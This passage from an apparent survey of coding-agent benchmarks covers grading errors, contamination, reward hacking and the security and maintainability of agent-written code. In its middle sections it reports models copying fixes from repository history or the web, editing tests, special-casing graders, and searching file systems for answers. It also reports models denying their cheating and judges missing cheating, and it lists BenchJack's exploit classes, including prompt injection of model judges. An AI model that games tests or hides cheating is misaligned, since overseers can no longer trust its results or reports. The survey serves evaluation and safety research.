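Missing information explained only some of the failures. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, each model's test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither completed more assignments. An analysis of Claude Opus 5.5's runs found that it often identified a requirement but didn't implement it correctly. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. An agent that relied on such reports to decide which of its own edits to keep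 would keep many that didn't work.

Strict tests also penalize agents more on large tasks. If one test in a hundred depends on something the agent could not have known, an assignment with 50 tests has a 39% chance of containing at least one such test. All-or-nothing grading would then make the assignment impossible to pass, however good the rest of the work was. Graders for long tasks therefore need even more careful checking than those for small repairs. Control patches, which accompany nearly half of the tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, are one way to check a grader for both kinds of error.

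### Whether the rankings survive

If the tests misjudge every agent in the same way, a leaderboard can have the wrong scores and still put the agents in the right order. In the formula above, when a and b are the same for two agents, the difference between their scores is

R₁ − R₂ = (t₁ − t₂)(1 − a − b).

With the earlier values of 10% and 15%, a true difference of eight points would appear as six. The agents' ranking changes only if the grader's errors help some agents more than others.

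Stricter grading changed the rankings of older agents fairly little. Yu and colleagues report that corrected grading changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 18 of the 44 on SWE-bench Lite, mostly through swaps between close neighbours. On SWE-bench Lite, no agent moved more than three places or lost more than 2.7 points. SWE-agent with GPT-4o dropped from 18.3% to 17.0%, just below SWE-agent with GPT-4, which went from 18.0% to 17.3%. Differences that small could also come from chance variation between runs. The three agents that Wang and colleagues studied stayed in the same order under both stricter rules, although the gap between LearnByInteract and OpenHands shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2 under the harsher rule.

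Those agents solved at most 62% of the tasks, so most of the differences between them came from tasks with sound tests. This is not true of agents that score near the top. An agent that scores 90% on SWE-bench Verified fails 50 tasks, fewer than the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. Two such agents could solve the same sound tasks and differ only in how often they guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

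Rankings also depend on how much information the instructions contain. In *RealSWE*, Lee (2026) rewrote tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in the style of real users' requests, without changing the reference patches. Of the real requests Lee examined, 88% gave little or no information beyond a description of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. The realistic wording lowered seven models' resolve rates by an average of 6.4 points and could change their ranking. The most useful details were what the user wanted to happen and why. Steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference.

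### An audit trail for leaderboards

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The audit trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests depend on, what the developers did to limit leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a separate score for that part.

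For the pylint task, the trail would record that the tests need a function called `get_annotation`. Readers could then discount the result, or the benchmark's developers could add the name to the instructions. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its overall findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other developers can't recalculate their scores using only the sound tasks.

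Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE but did not say how it had chosen or checked the tasks. The rule is harder to apply in full to private benchmarks, because publishing a task's hidden requirements could give away part of the answer. A company could still publish the number of faulty tasks, the kinds of fault and a score on the remaining tasks.

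The amount of labor required is a more serious obstacle. Having six engineers review each of 138 tasks takes at least 828 reviews, and the engineers' part of the SWE-bench Pro audit took 1,430. Agents can now do much of this work, though in that audit they found fewer weak tests than the engineers did.

Developers who use a benchmark to choose between two versions of an agent need a much smaller audit, because only the tasks on which the versions' results differ affect the choice. In the earlier example of a two-point gain, there were 20 such tasks out of 500. The developers can read those 20 pairs of patches to check whether the new version really repaired more bugs, although this would miss wrong patches on tasks that both versions passed.

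## Memorised answers and graders that can be gamed

Reading the patches would still not show whether the agent worked them out itself, because the model may have seen the repair in training, or the agent may have looked it up during the attempt. Some graders also have weaknesses that let an agent pass without repairing anything. Each of these raises the score without the agent being any better at repairing software.

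### What models remember of SWE-bench

Contamination means that benchmark tasks or their solutions appear in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its issues and fixes come from public repositories that many companies train models on.

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether three other models had memorised the tasks. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, issue, reference patch and tests, then had 15 turns to elicit memorised details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could adapt to earlier answers by changing its questions, the other model's general instructions and even the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information had appeared, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, a second judge checked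 every strong case to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

One of these is Grosse's username bug. From the task's identifier alone, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change. Its pattern starts with `^`, as in Django's merged patch, whereas Grosse had suggested `\A`, so its training data evidently included the patch as well as the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced from memory a four-line change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the comment above it word for word.

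GPT-5.2 received the identifier and part of the issue title for the task about logins without a username. It named the right file and method and wrote the two-line check, including the password condition, which was not in the hint. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but the model put the check too early, the mistake that could lock out users who log in with an email address. A model can therefore remember enough of a fix to show that it has seen it and still reproduce it incorrectly.

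OpenAI didn't publish a count of contaminated tasks. The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to their scores.

Memory probably helps most on tasks whose tests require something the issue leaves out. In another Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1, a detail from the project's release notes. Removing every SWE-bench task from the training data would not have prevented this, because release notes are ordinary documentation that a programmer might be expected to know.

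### What fresh and private tasks fix

OpenAI advises benchmark makers to password-protect published tasks, and model developers to filter their training data for canary strings. These are unique pieces of text that benchmark makers put in their files so that others can recognise the files and exclude them. Both measures rely on other people's cooperation.

Fresh tasks prevent memorised answers only until the next models train on them, and replacing them makes old scores hard to reproduce. Private tasks last longer, but outsiders can't rerun the benchmark or look into a disputed failure. Releasing only some of the tasks, as Vrdoljak and colleagues did, also lets researchers test for contamination. If the public and private tasks are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them.

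Less exposure seems to reduce memorisation. When OpenAI probed models on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete reference patch.

None of this stops an agent from finding the answer while it works. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination and points out that it can affect tasks newer than the model. Any benchmark built from bugs that people have already fixed is vulnerable, because the fix exists somewhere.

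### Answers copied from the project's history

Copying an available answer is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task it is meant to measure. The best-known case on SWE-bench is IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model whose makers first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the reference patch from the repository's commit history. aicybr's technical review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, explains that the makers had used outdated containers in which changes made after the bug were still visible. The makers reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

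It was probably an oversight. The lab had published its trajectories, and a SWE-bench author wrote on Hacker News that the benchmark's own containers no longer had the leak.

Copied answers made up a quarter of the 81.4% score, or about 20 points, yet the corrected score is only 5.2 points lower. The model could apparently solve most of the copied tasks without copying. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Pro, where a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them. The share of copied answers therefore exaggerates the effect of copying on the score, and a rerun with the leak closed gives a better estimate.

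*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports two measurements that Jain made for Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own model, Composer. In June 2026, Jain used a model to audit 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without showing it which attempts had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving the fix instead of deriving it, mostly by finding the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web. Jain then removed the projects' history and blocked network access except for installing packages. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

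Jain repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers more programming languages. The table gives each model's result at its highest listed reasoning setting.

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
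| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open environment but by only 6.0 in the sealed one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions came from access to known fixes. Cursor has a commercial interest in how these models compare, but Jain reports the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro for Cursor's own model.

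The size of the effect depends heavily on the instructions. Jain found a loss of under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro as well, but *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the model's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% without the later commits. In the same paper, when agents were told to inspect the project's history, the leak raised scores by 17 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 21 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

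This leak is a serious problem for a self-modifying agent. "Inspect the project's history" is sensible advice for a programmer, and an agent might add it to its own prompt. If the selection benchmark has this leak, that line could raise the score far more than most real improvements to a scaffold, and the developers would keep it.

### Graders that trust the agent's own changes

Hiding the answers doesn't protect the grader from tampering. SWE-bench applies the agent's patch to the repository, restores the task's test files, then runs the tests there and accepts the results. The agent's other changes stay in place while the tests run and can affect the results. Wang, Li and colleagues showed that an agent could use this to pass almost every task.

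They reviewed past cases of reward hacking across many benchmarks and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution into the evaluator | The grader executes material that the agent controls |
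| Prompt injection of a model judge | The agent's answer can influence the model that marks it |
| Weak string matching | An answer earns credit for containing the right words |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs |

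They then built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for these flaws. To prove that a flaw matters, BenchJack has to raise the score without solving any task. It must start the benchmark in the normal way and use only the information and actions available to a model during a real test.

Results reported in May 2026 cover ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. BenchJack found 219 flaws in them and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, so one bad decision about where the grader runs can matter more than many small bugs.

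BenchJack also works with a second agent that repairs the flaws. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. Only SWE-bench Pro, AgentBench, WebArena and OSWorld improved enough to be worth further rounds. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each could still be exploited, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first round, because extra checks can't make up for a design that lets the agent influence its own grading.

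Some benchmarks have since changed that design. BenchJack examined an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench. According to Artificial Analysis, version 4.1 now runs any agent code needed for grading in a separate process as an untrusted user. For SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that the original grader would give full marks to a script that edited no source code. Their version copies the agent's patch into a clean container and grades it there, which removes any tampering outside the patch. Because the patch itself can contain tampering, their grader also undoes changes to test files, and they audit trajectories.

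### Cheating that nobody asked for

BenchJack's agent had instructions to look for exploits, so its near-perfect scores measure how badly a grader can fail, not how often models exploit those failures without being told to.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the second in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests of existing tasks to contradict the instructions. For the username bug, an altered test might require Django to accept the trailing newline that the issue asks it to reject. No honest solution can pass such a test, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat. They kept only tasks where both the reference patch and an empty patch failed, which left 349 from SWE-bench Verified. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told to leave them alone and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

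GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks when the altered tests had one wrong expected value, and on 54% when the tests contained a contradiction. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that checked for a particular test and handled it as a special case.

These rates are from 2025 models. They don't carry over to ordinary SWE-bench scores, because SWE-bench hides its tests. In the experiment, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, though it also lowered honest performance on the original tasks. Visible, editable tests are closer to the conditions of everyday programming and of an agent's work on its own scaffold.

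Letting agents flag a task for a person to look at also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on the self-contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. So some of the cheating was a response to having no acceptable way to stop.

Later models still cheat, mostly on hard tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on early tasks from the MirrorCode benchmark. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

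An independent evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can disrupt a measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the human working time of tasks it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours |
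| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

The first estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. A rule about cheating changed the result 24-fold, far more than any statistical error in a resolve rate.

Agents also look for answers when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. The environment had no network access and none of the repositories' later history, so cheating couldn't succeed. Nearly every model tried anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched for later changes in the repository, then in its internal storage, and then across the rest of the file system. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might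 still be present.

The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which made no attempt that Gui considered cheating. Gui takes this as a sign that Anthropic has resolved earlier problems, but the same model retrieved most of its successful answers in Jain's open environment. Gui used different tasks and another scaffold, allowed the agents only to read files and propose a solution, and counted routine browsing of the history as honest. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, so a low cheating rate in one environment is weak evidence about another.

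Its successor, Claude Opus 5, did better, but with the network open it still contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts on the repaired SWE-bench Pro and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Dan and colleagues report that it still solved 99.4% of the tasks with the network closed.

It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. Jain found that newer Claude models cheated more and that the pattern was weaker in GPT models, while Zhong and colleagues found that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested on hacking exercises tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. AISI suspects that training methods matter more than capability.

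Gui attributes the habit to training, where models earn rewards in environments that leak the answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lends this some support. It reports an audit of training environments that found 60 that revealed the reference answer in some form. In one collection of repository tasks, agents still fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions after the history was removed. In another collection, 11 of the 19 perfect rewards came from such fetches. Training on those rewards would teach a model to look for the answer first.

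Instructions can reduce shortcuts. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explicitly told three open-weight models to construct original solutions. The models took far fewer shortcuts, and their ability to solve tasks hardly changed. Vaguer requests seem less dependable. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", and 95% after a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Ludwig and colleagues say that a prompt can't replace proper isolation.

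### How reliably evaluators catch it

Artificial Analysis gives zero to any passing attempt it judges to be reward hacking, and publishes each agent's rate of reward hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a judge model reads the full trajectory of every passing attempt alongside the tests and the reference solution. On FrontierCode, a program checks for fixed signs, such as access to the original pull request, and sends doubtful cases to a judge.

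An agent keeps its points if it searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task. This scoring rule is fair, but it means the published rates count only successful cheating, not the failed attempts that Gui counted. In 2025, CAISI found a large gap between attempted and successful cheating. All five models it examined on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks tried to edit the tests at least once, but none gained by it because the grader restores those files.

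In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and that extra hidden tests added little. Ludwig and colleagues' panel of model judges agreed with people 87.8% of the time.

ImpossibleBench is a harder test because every pass is known to be a cheat. Judges based on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short, self-contained problems. On repository tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. One Django task asked the agent to stop using outdated option names, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 complied with the test and justified this as backward compatibility, which the judge accepted. Current judges are stronger models, but they have to assess explanations from stronger agents.

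A judge that misses 40% of cheating cases would turn a true cheating rate of 10% into a reported 6%. If it misses some agents' cheating methods more often than others', it could also change their ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score on FrontierCode and also judges the doubtful cases there, so it sometimes judges its own attempts.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained no mention of the cheating. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

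For an agent that rewrites itself, these errors can build up. If developers discard every version that a judge catches cheating, the remaining versions include honest ones and ones that cheat in ways the judge can't recognise. METR raises a similar concern about training. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR writes that if a later model showed much less open misbehaviour, it might have learned to evade detection.

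## Whether code that passes is secure and stays maintainable

An agent can solve a task without cheating, under fair tests, and still write code that is insecure or hard to change. Functional tests check that a program does what its users want. They seldom include the inputs an attacker would try, and they don't measure how much work the next change will take. Both problems become more serious when people, or the agent itself, build on the code.

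### A log entry that nobody wrote

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, give an example of a line that models often write when a Python program has to log a message:

```
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

A functional test might send the message "hello" and check that the log contains the time and the word. The line passes. But an attacker can send "hello", then a newline, then some text in the format of another entry. The log would then look like this:

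```
[09:00] Received: hello
[09:01] Received: shutdown approved
```

The program received one message, but the log contains two. The fix is to remove or escape the newline, the same invisible character that Django's username check let through. A functional test would catch the mistake only if the test's author had thought of the attack.

### Grading for both at once

Security benchmarks give each task two sets of tests. Functional tests check that the code works, and security tests attack it with input designed to exploit a particular weakness. The main score counts only code that passes both.

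Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, use three rates. P is the share of attempts that pass the functional tests, J is the share that pass both sets, and

S = J / P

is the share of working code that is secure. They judge agents mainly by J. The security tests alone would be a poor score, because a function that rejects every input passes them. S leaves out that function, since it doesn't work, but S can still rise for the wrong reason.

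Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 80 work and 40 of those are secure. J, the share of all programs that both work and are secure, is 40%. S, the share of working programs that are secure, is 50%. A new instruction then makes the agent so cautious that 30 of the insecure programs stop working. S rises to 80%, although the agent has written no additional secure programs. J correctly stays at 40%, but it doesn't show the loss of 30 working programs, so P, the share of all programs that work, has to be reported with it.

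### CWEval and three generations of models

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of short programming tasks with tests for both correctness and security. Each task is to write a single function that involves a security risk, but the instructions don't mention security. The risks come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that can make software vulnerable.

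Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 32 models, covering three successive generations from each of seven developers, on CWEval's 119 tasks, with 100 attempts per task. In every family, the newest flagship model wrote working, secure code more often than the first. Even so, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the newest flagships' programs worked but were insecure.

Models can get better at writing working code without reducing the share of their programs that work but are insecure. Google's flagship model produced working code in 69% of attempts in 2024 and 94% in 2026. Its rate of working, secure code rose by about as much, so the share that worked but was insecure hardly changed. For OpenAI's models, this share fell by about 20 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but it did not fall further with GPT-5.6 Sol.

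Nearly every model failed almost every time on log injection, the weakness in the example above. Newer models also made mistakes that their predecessors had avoided. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 worst weaknesses. In one group of tasks, earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that searched for a user's text literally. The newest ones wrote code that treated the text as a pattern, which is more flexible but lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes an enormous amount of computation to match.

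The available tools also affect security. When the task was to verify a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library prevents this flaw by requiring the programmer to specify which algorithm to accept. A scaffold that gives the model safe tools could therefore improve security without changing the model.

### Whole applications and real repositories

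BaxBench has larger tasks, in which the model writes the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server and handles users' requests. Its 392 tasks cover 28 scenarios, each in 14 programming frameworks. The grader runs functional tests on the finished application and then tries to break into it. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that in the original experiments, the attacks succeeded against around half of the working applications.

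*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports two more recent runs. In one, a model with no security reminder wrote 26 working applications out of 28, and 17 of those were secure. In the other, an agent that received security requirements wrote 19 working applications, and 16 were secure. S, the share of working applications that were secure, was higher in the second run (84% against 65%), but the first produced one more secure application. The runs used different frameworks and set-ups, so they don't show whether the requirements helped. The security tests also did not finish for five applications in the first run and ten in the second.

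Passing a security test only means that the code withstood the attacks in that test. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used language models to write new attacks for BaxBench's 28 scenarios, and more than twice as many solutions failed the new security tests as failed the original ones. The extra failures don't seem to come from unfair tests, because a manual audit of the 71 new tests found only one unsound. BaxBench's security scores are therefore probably too high.

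In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SusVibes from security mistakes in real Python projects. For each task, they found a change that fixed a vulnerability in an existing feature and restored the code to the version before that change. They had SWE-agent delete the feature and write a request for it that doesn't mention security. The agent under test then has to write the feature again. The reference solutions average 175 lines. The project's older tests check whether the feature works, and the tests that came with the security fix check whether it is safe.

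They checked the tests on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail both the functional and the security tests, the old vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both. People also read every security test and rewrote those that depended on the details of one implementation, the same fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. In 2025, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 57% of the 186 tasks, but working and secure code for only 11.8%.

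Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, now runs newer agents on a 200-task version. By June 2026, its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* had results for 21 combinations of agent and model. Two of them, both using the coding agent Cursor, tied for the highest functional score at 84.9%, so a resolve rate would have shown no difference between them. With GPT-5.5, 24.0% of the solutions also passed the security tests, compared with 11.2% with Claude Opus 4.6.

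Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, gives results from September.

| Model | Agent | Secure share of working patches (S) | Works (P) | Works and is secure (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 42.9% | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 41.5% | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 43.9% | 73.7% | 32.4% |
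| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 29.7% | 67.6% | 20.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 32.4% | 60.3% | 19.6% |

The best joint score rose by more than 13 points in about three months, so security is improving. But 89 of Claude Fable 5.1's 156 working patches failed the security tests. Haynes points out that a company would have to review all 156 to find the 67 secure ones. At half an hour per patch and $100 an hour, the review would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 for running the agent.

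The ranking of the leaders is uncertain. Each agent attempted each task once, and the standard error of the top joint score is about 3.6 points, slightly more than its lead over GPT-6 Astra. The order also depends on Endor Labs' choice to give no credit for solutions that a model judge decides the agent remembered or looked up (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). If those solutions had counted, Claude Opus 5 would have led Claude Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3%.

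Endor Labs benefits commercially when agents' code looks unsafe, but it repeated four of the original evaluations. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports joint scores from those reruns within three points of the published ones. The one difference in the later tests is that Endor Labs tells agents to follow good security practice, whereas the original requests gave no such advice.

These percentages don't describe ordinary code, because every task involves a feature that human developers once got wrong. Some of the mistakes are very subtle. In the Vyper compiler, a program that copied a list onto itself stored the list's new length before copying the contents, so checks against reading or writing past the end of the list relied on the wrong length. The fix was to copy first and store the length afterwards, but every functional test would still pass if someone swapped the two lines back.

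In a presentation of the SusVibes results, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that giving agents hints about the likely weakness improved security by only about three points and reduced functional success by up to seven. Agents have similar trouble in C and C++, where the best agent produced correct, secure code for 23.8% of the 105 tasks in *SecureVibeBench*, according to Guo and colleagues.

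### PRECEPT and agents that learn from security failures

Guo and colleagues tested whether coding agents that have fixed a vulnerability avoid it next time. They used Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6. When an agent wrote working but insecure code, they showed it the failing security tests and asked for a fix, and the agents succeeded 85.7% of the time. In a new session, on tasks with the same type of weakness, the agents made that type of mistake in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% without any earlier failure and fix. Fixing the earlier code had changed neither θ nor Σ, so almost nothing carried over.

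Guo and colleagues call the missing ability security self-improvement. Their definition has four conditions:

- Own experience: the agent learns only from its own attempts on training tasks, their test results and any reference fixes.
- Persistence: after a failure, the agent makes the same type of mistake less often in later sessions.
- New code: J rises on groups of tasks that played no part in the learning.
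- No regression: P stays within three points of the unmodified agent's rate.

PRECEPT tries to meet these conditions by changing a library of written security principles that the agent reads before it starts work. The library is part of Σ, and the rest of the agent stays fixed. The library starts with published guidance, mainly from the software security organisation OWASP. PRECEPT then runs the agent on training tasks, and separate instances of the same model work out why it failed. The library may have lacked the relevant principle, or the agent may have failed to read it, misapplied it, or applied it so strictly that the code rejects valid input.

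These instances then draft a revision that covers a class of code rather than one task. For example, a rule about redirecting web visitors must state when it applies, what the code must check and which redirects the code must still allow. PRECEPT tests the old and new libraries side by side in fresh runs and keeps the revision if it appears to help.

It also compares every candidate with both the previous version and the original agent. The comparison with the original reveals losses that build up over a long series of changes. If each of ten revisions lowered functional success by two points, every one would be within a three-point tolerance of the version before it, but the total loss would be 20 points.

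Guo and colleagues tested the final libraries on 129 held-out Python tasks from the benchmark SeCodePLT.

| Agent | Works (P) | Works and is secure (J) | Secure share of working code (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 51.3% → 51.4% | 41.7% → 50.6% | 81.3% → 98.5% |
| Claude Code | 46.3% → 49.8% | 36.9% → 48.5% | 79.7% → 97.1% |
| Qwen Code | 45.0% → 48.9% | 36.9% → 47.8% | 81.9% → 97.8% |

The last column is the most impressive, but only about half of the agents' programs work, so they produce working, secure code in about half of their attempts. The gain in J is still substantial at 9 to 12 points, roughly half the gain on the training tasks. The lessons also lasted into the later tasks of the first experiment, where agents with the library repeated the earlier type of mistake in 11.5% of attempts, compared with 26.7% without it. Notes that the agents wrote for themselves on request reduced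 the rate to 15.0%.

Some principles made the agent's code worse on tasks other than the ones they came from. One principle was to fill in text templates with a particular Python function. Templates in another group of tasks used double braces, which that function interprets differently, so a page that should have greeted Alice showed "{Alice}". A library that Qwen Code had learned from SeCodePLT's Python tasks also improved security on CWEval's Python tasks, but lowered functional success on its C, C++ and JavaScript tasks.

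In real repositories, PRECEPT made no measurable difference. On 48 SusVibes tasks, Codex's joint rate was 6.9% both without a library and with one learned from other SusVibes tasks. In about half of the failures that Guo and colleagues examined, the agent needed to know how the particular project enforces security, which general principles don't cover. When the agent read the guidance at all, it usually did so long before making most of its edits. There is therefore good evidence of security self-improvement on short functions, but none in repositories.

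### Code that an agent has to extend

Reviewers can judge whether code looks tidy, as METR's maintainers did, but making the agent change its own code later tests maintainability more directly. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 problems, each spread over three to eight rounds. In one, the agent first builds a program that searches Python files. In later rounds, the program must also handle other programming languages, search by code structure and make automatic corrections. If the agent built the first version around Python alone, it has to rewrite much of it.

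In each round, the agent receives the new requirements and its earlier code, but no record of its previous reasoning. It never sees the tests, which cover the new features and everything from earlier rounds, so an old mistake continues to count. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of rounds, or 28.1% without the tests from earlier rounds.

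To measure how the code changes, Orlanski and colleagues use cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function and rises with every decision, such as an `if`. They give each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(number of lines)

They measure erosion as the share of the program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 12 and 100 lines, and four functions with complexity 3 and 16 lines each. The large function weighs 120 and the small ones 12 each, so erosion is 120/168, or 71%. They also measure verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

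Erosion increased during 77% of attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, with near-identical code for each of seven options. The share of rounds that passed the tests of basic features fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per round more than doubled. The later requirements may have been harder, so the worse structure may not explain the whole decline.

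Code written by people also deteriorates, but less. In the histories of 473 Python projects, erosion increased in 53% and averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' code. The agents' erosion also grew about five times as fast per step. The growth comparison is rough, because a step in the benchmark is a new feature in a small program, while the human figures come from sampled changes to existing projects.

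Agents told to avoid common kinds of bad code wrote cleaner code at first, but the instructions generally didn't slow its decline. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A developer who chose prompts by test results would have rejected the one that produced cleaner code.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing projects instead. Each of its 100 tasks covers an average of 233 days of a project's real history. One agent looks at the tests that the project's later version passes and the current code fails, and writes up to five requirements. Another agent changes the code to meet them, without running the tests. The two agents repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

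The score, EvoScore, is based on the agent's progress after each round. If aᵢ is the share of the missing tests gained by round i (or a negative number if the code is now worse than at the start), then over N rounds

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ).

When γ is above 1, later rounds count more, which rewards an agent whose early work makes later changes easier. Changing γ changed the ranking, with MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models doing relatively better when early rounds counted more, and Kimi, GLM and Qwen models when later rounds did.

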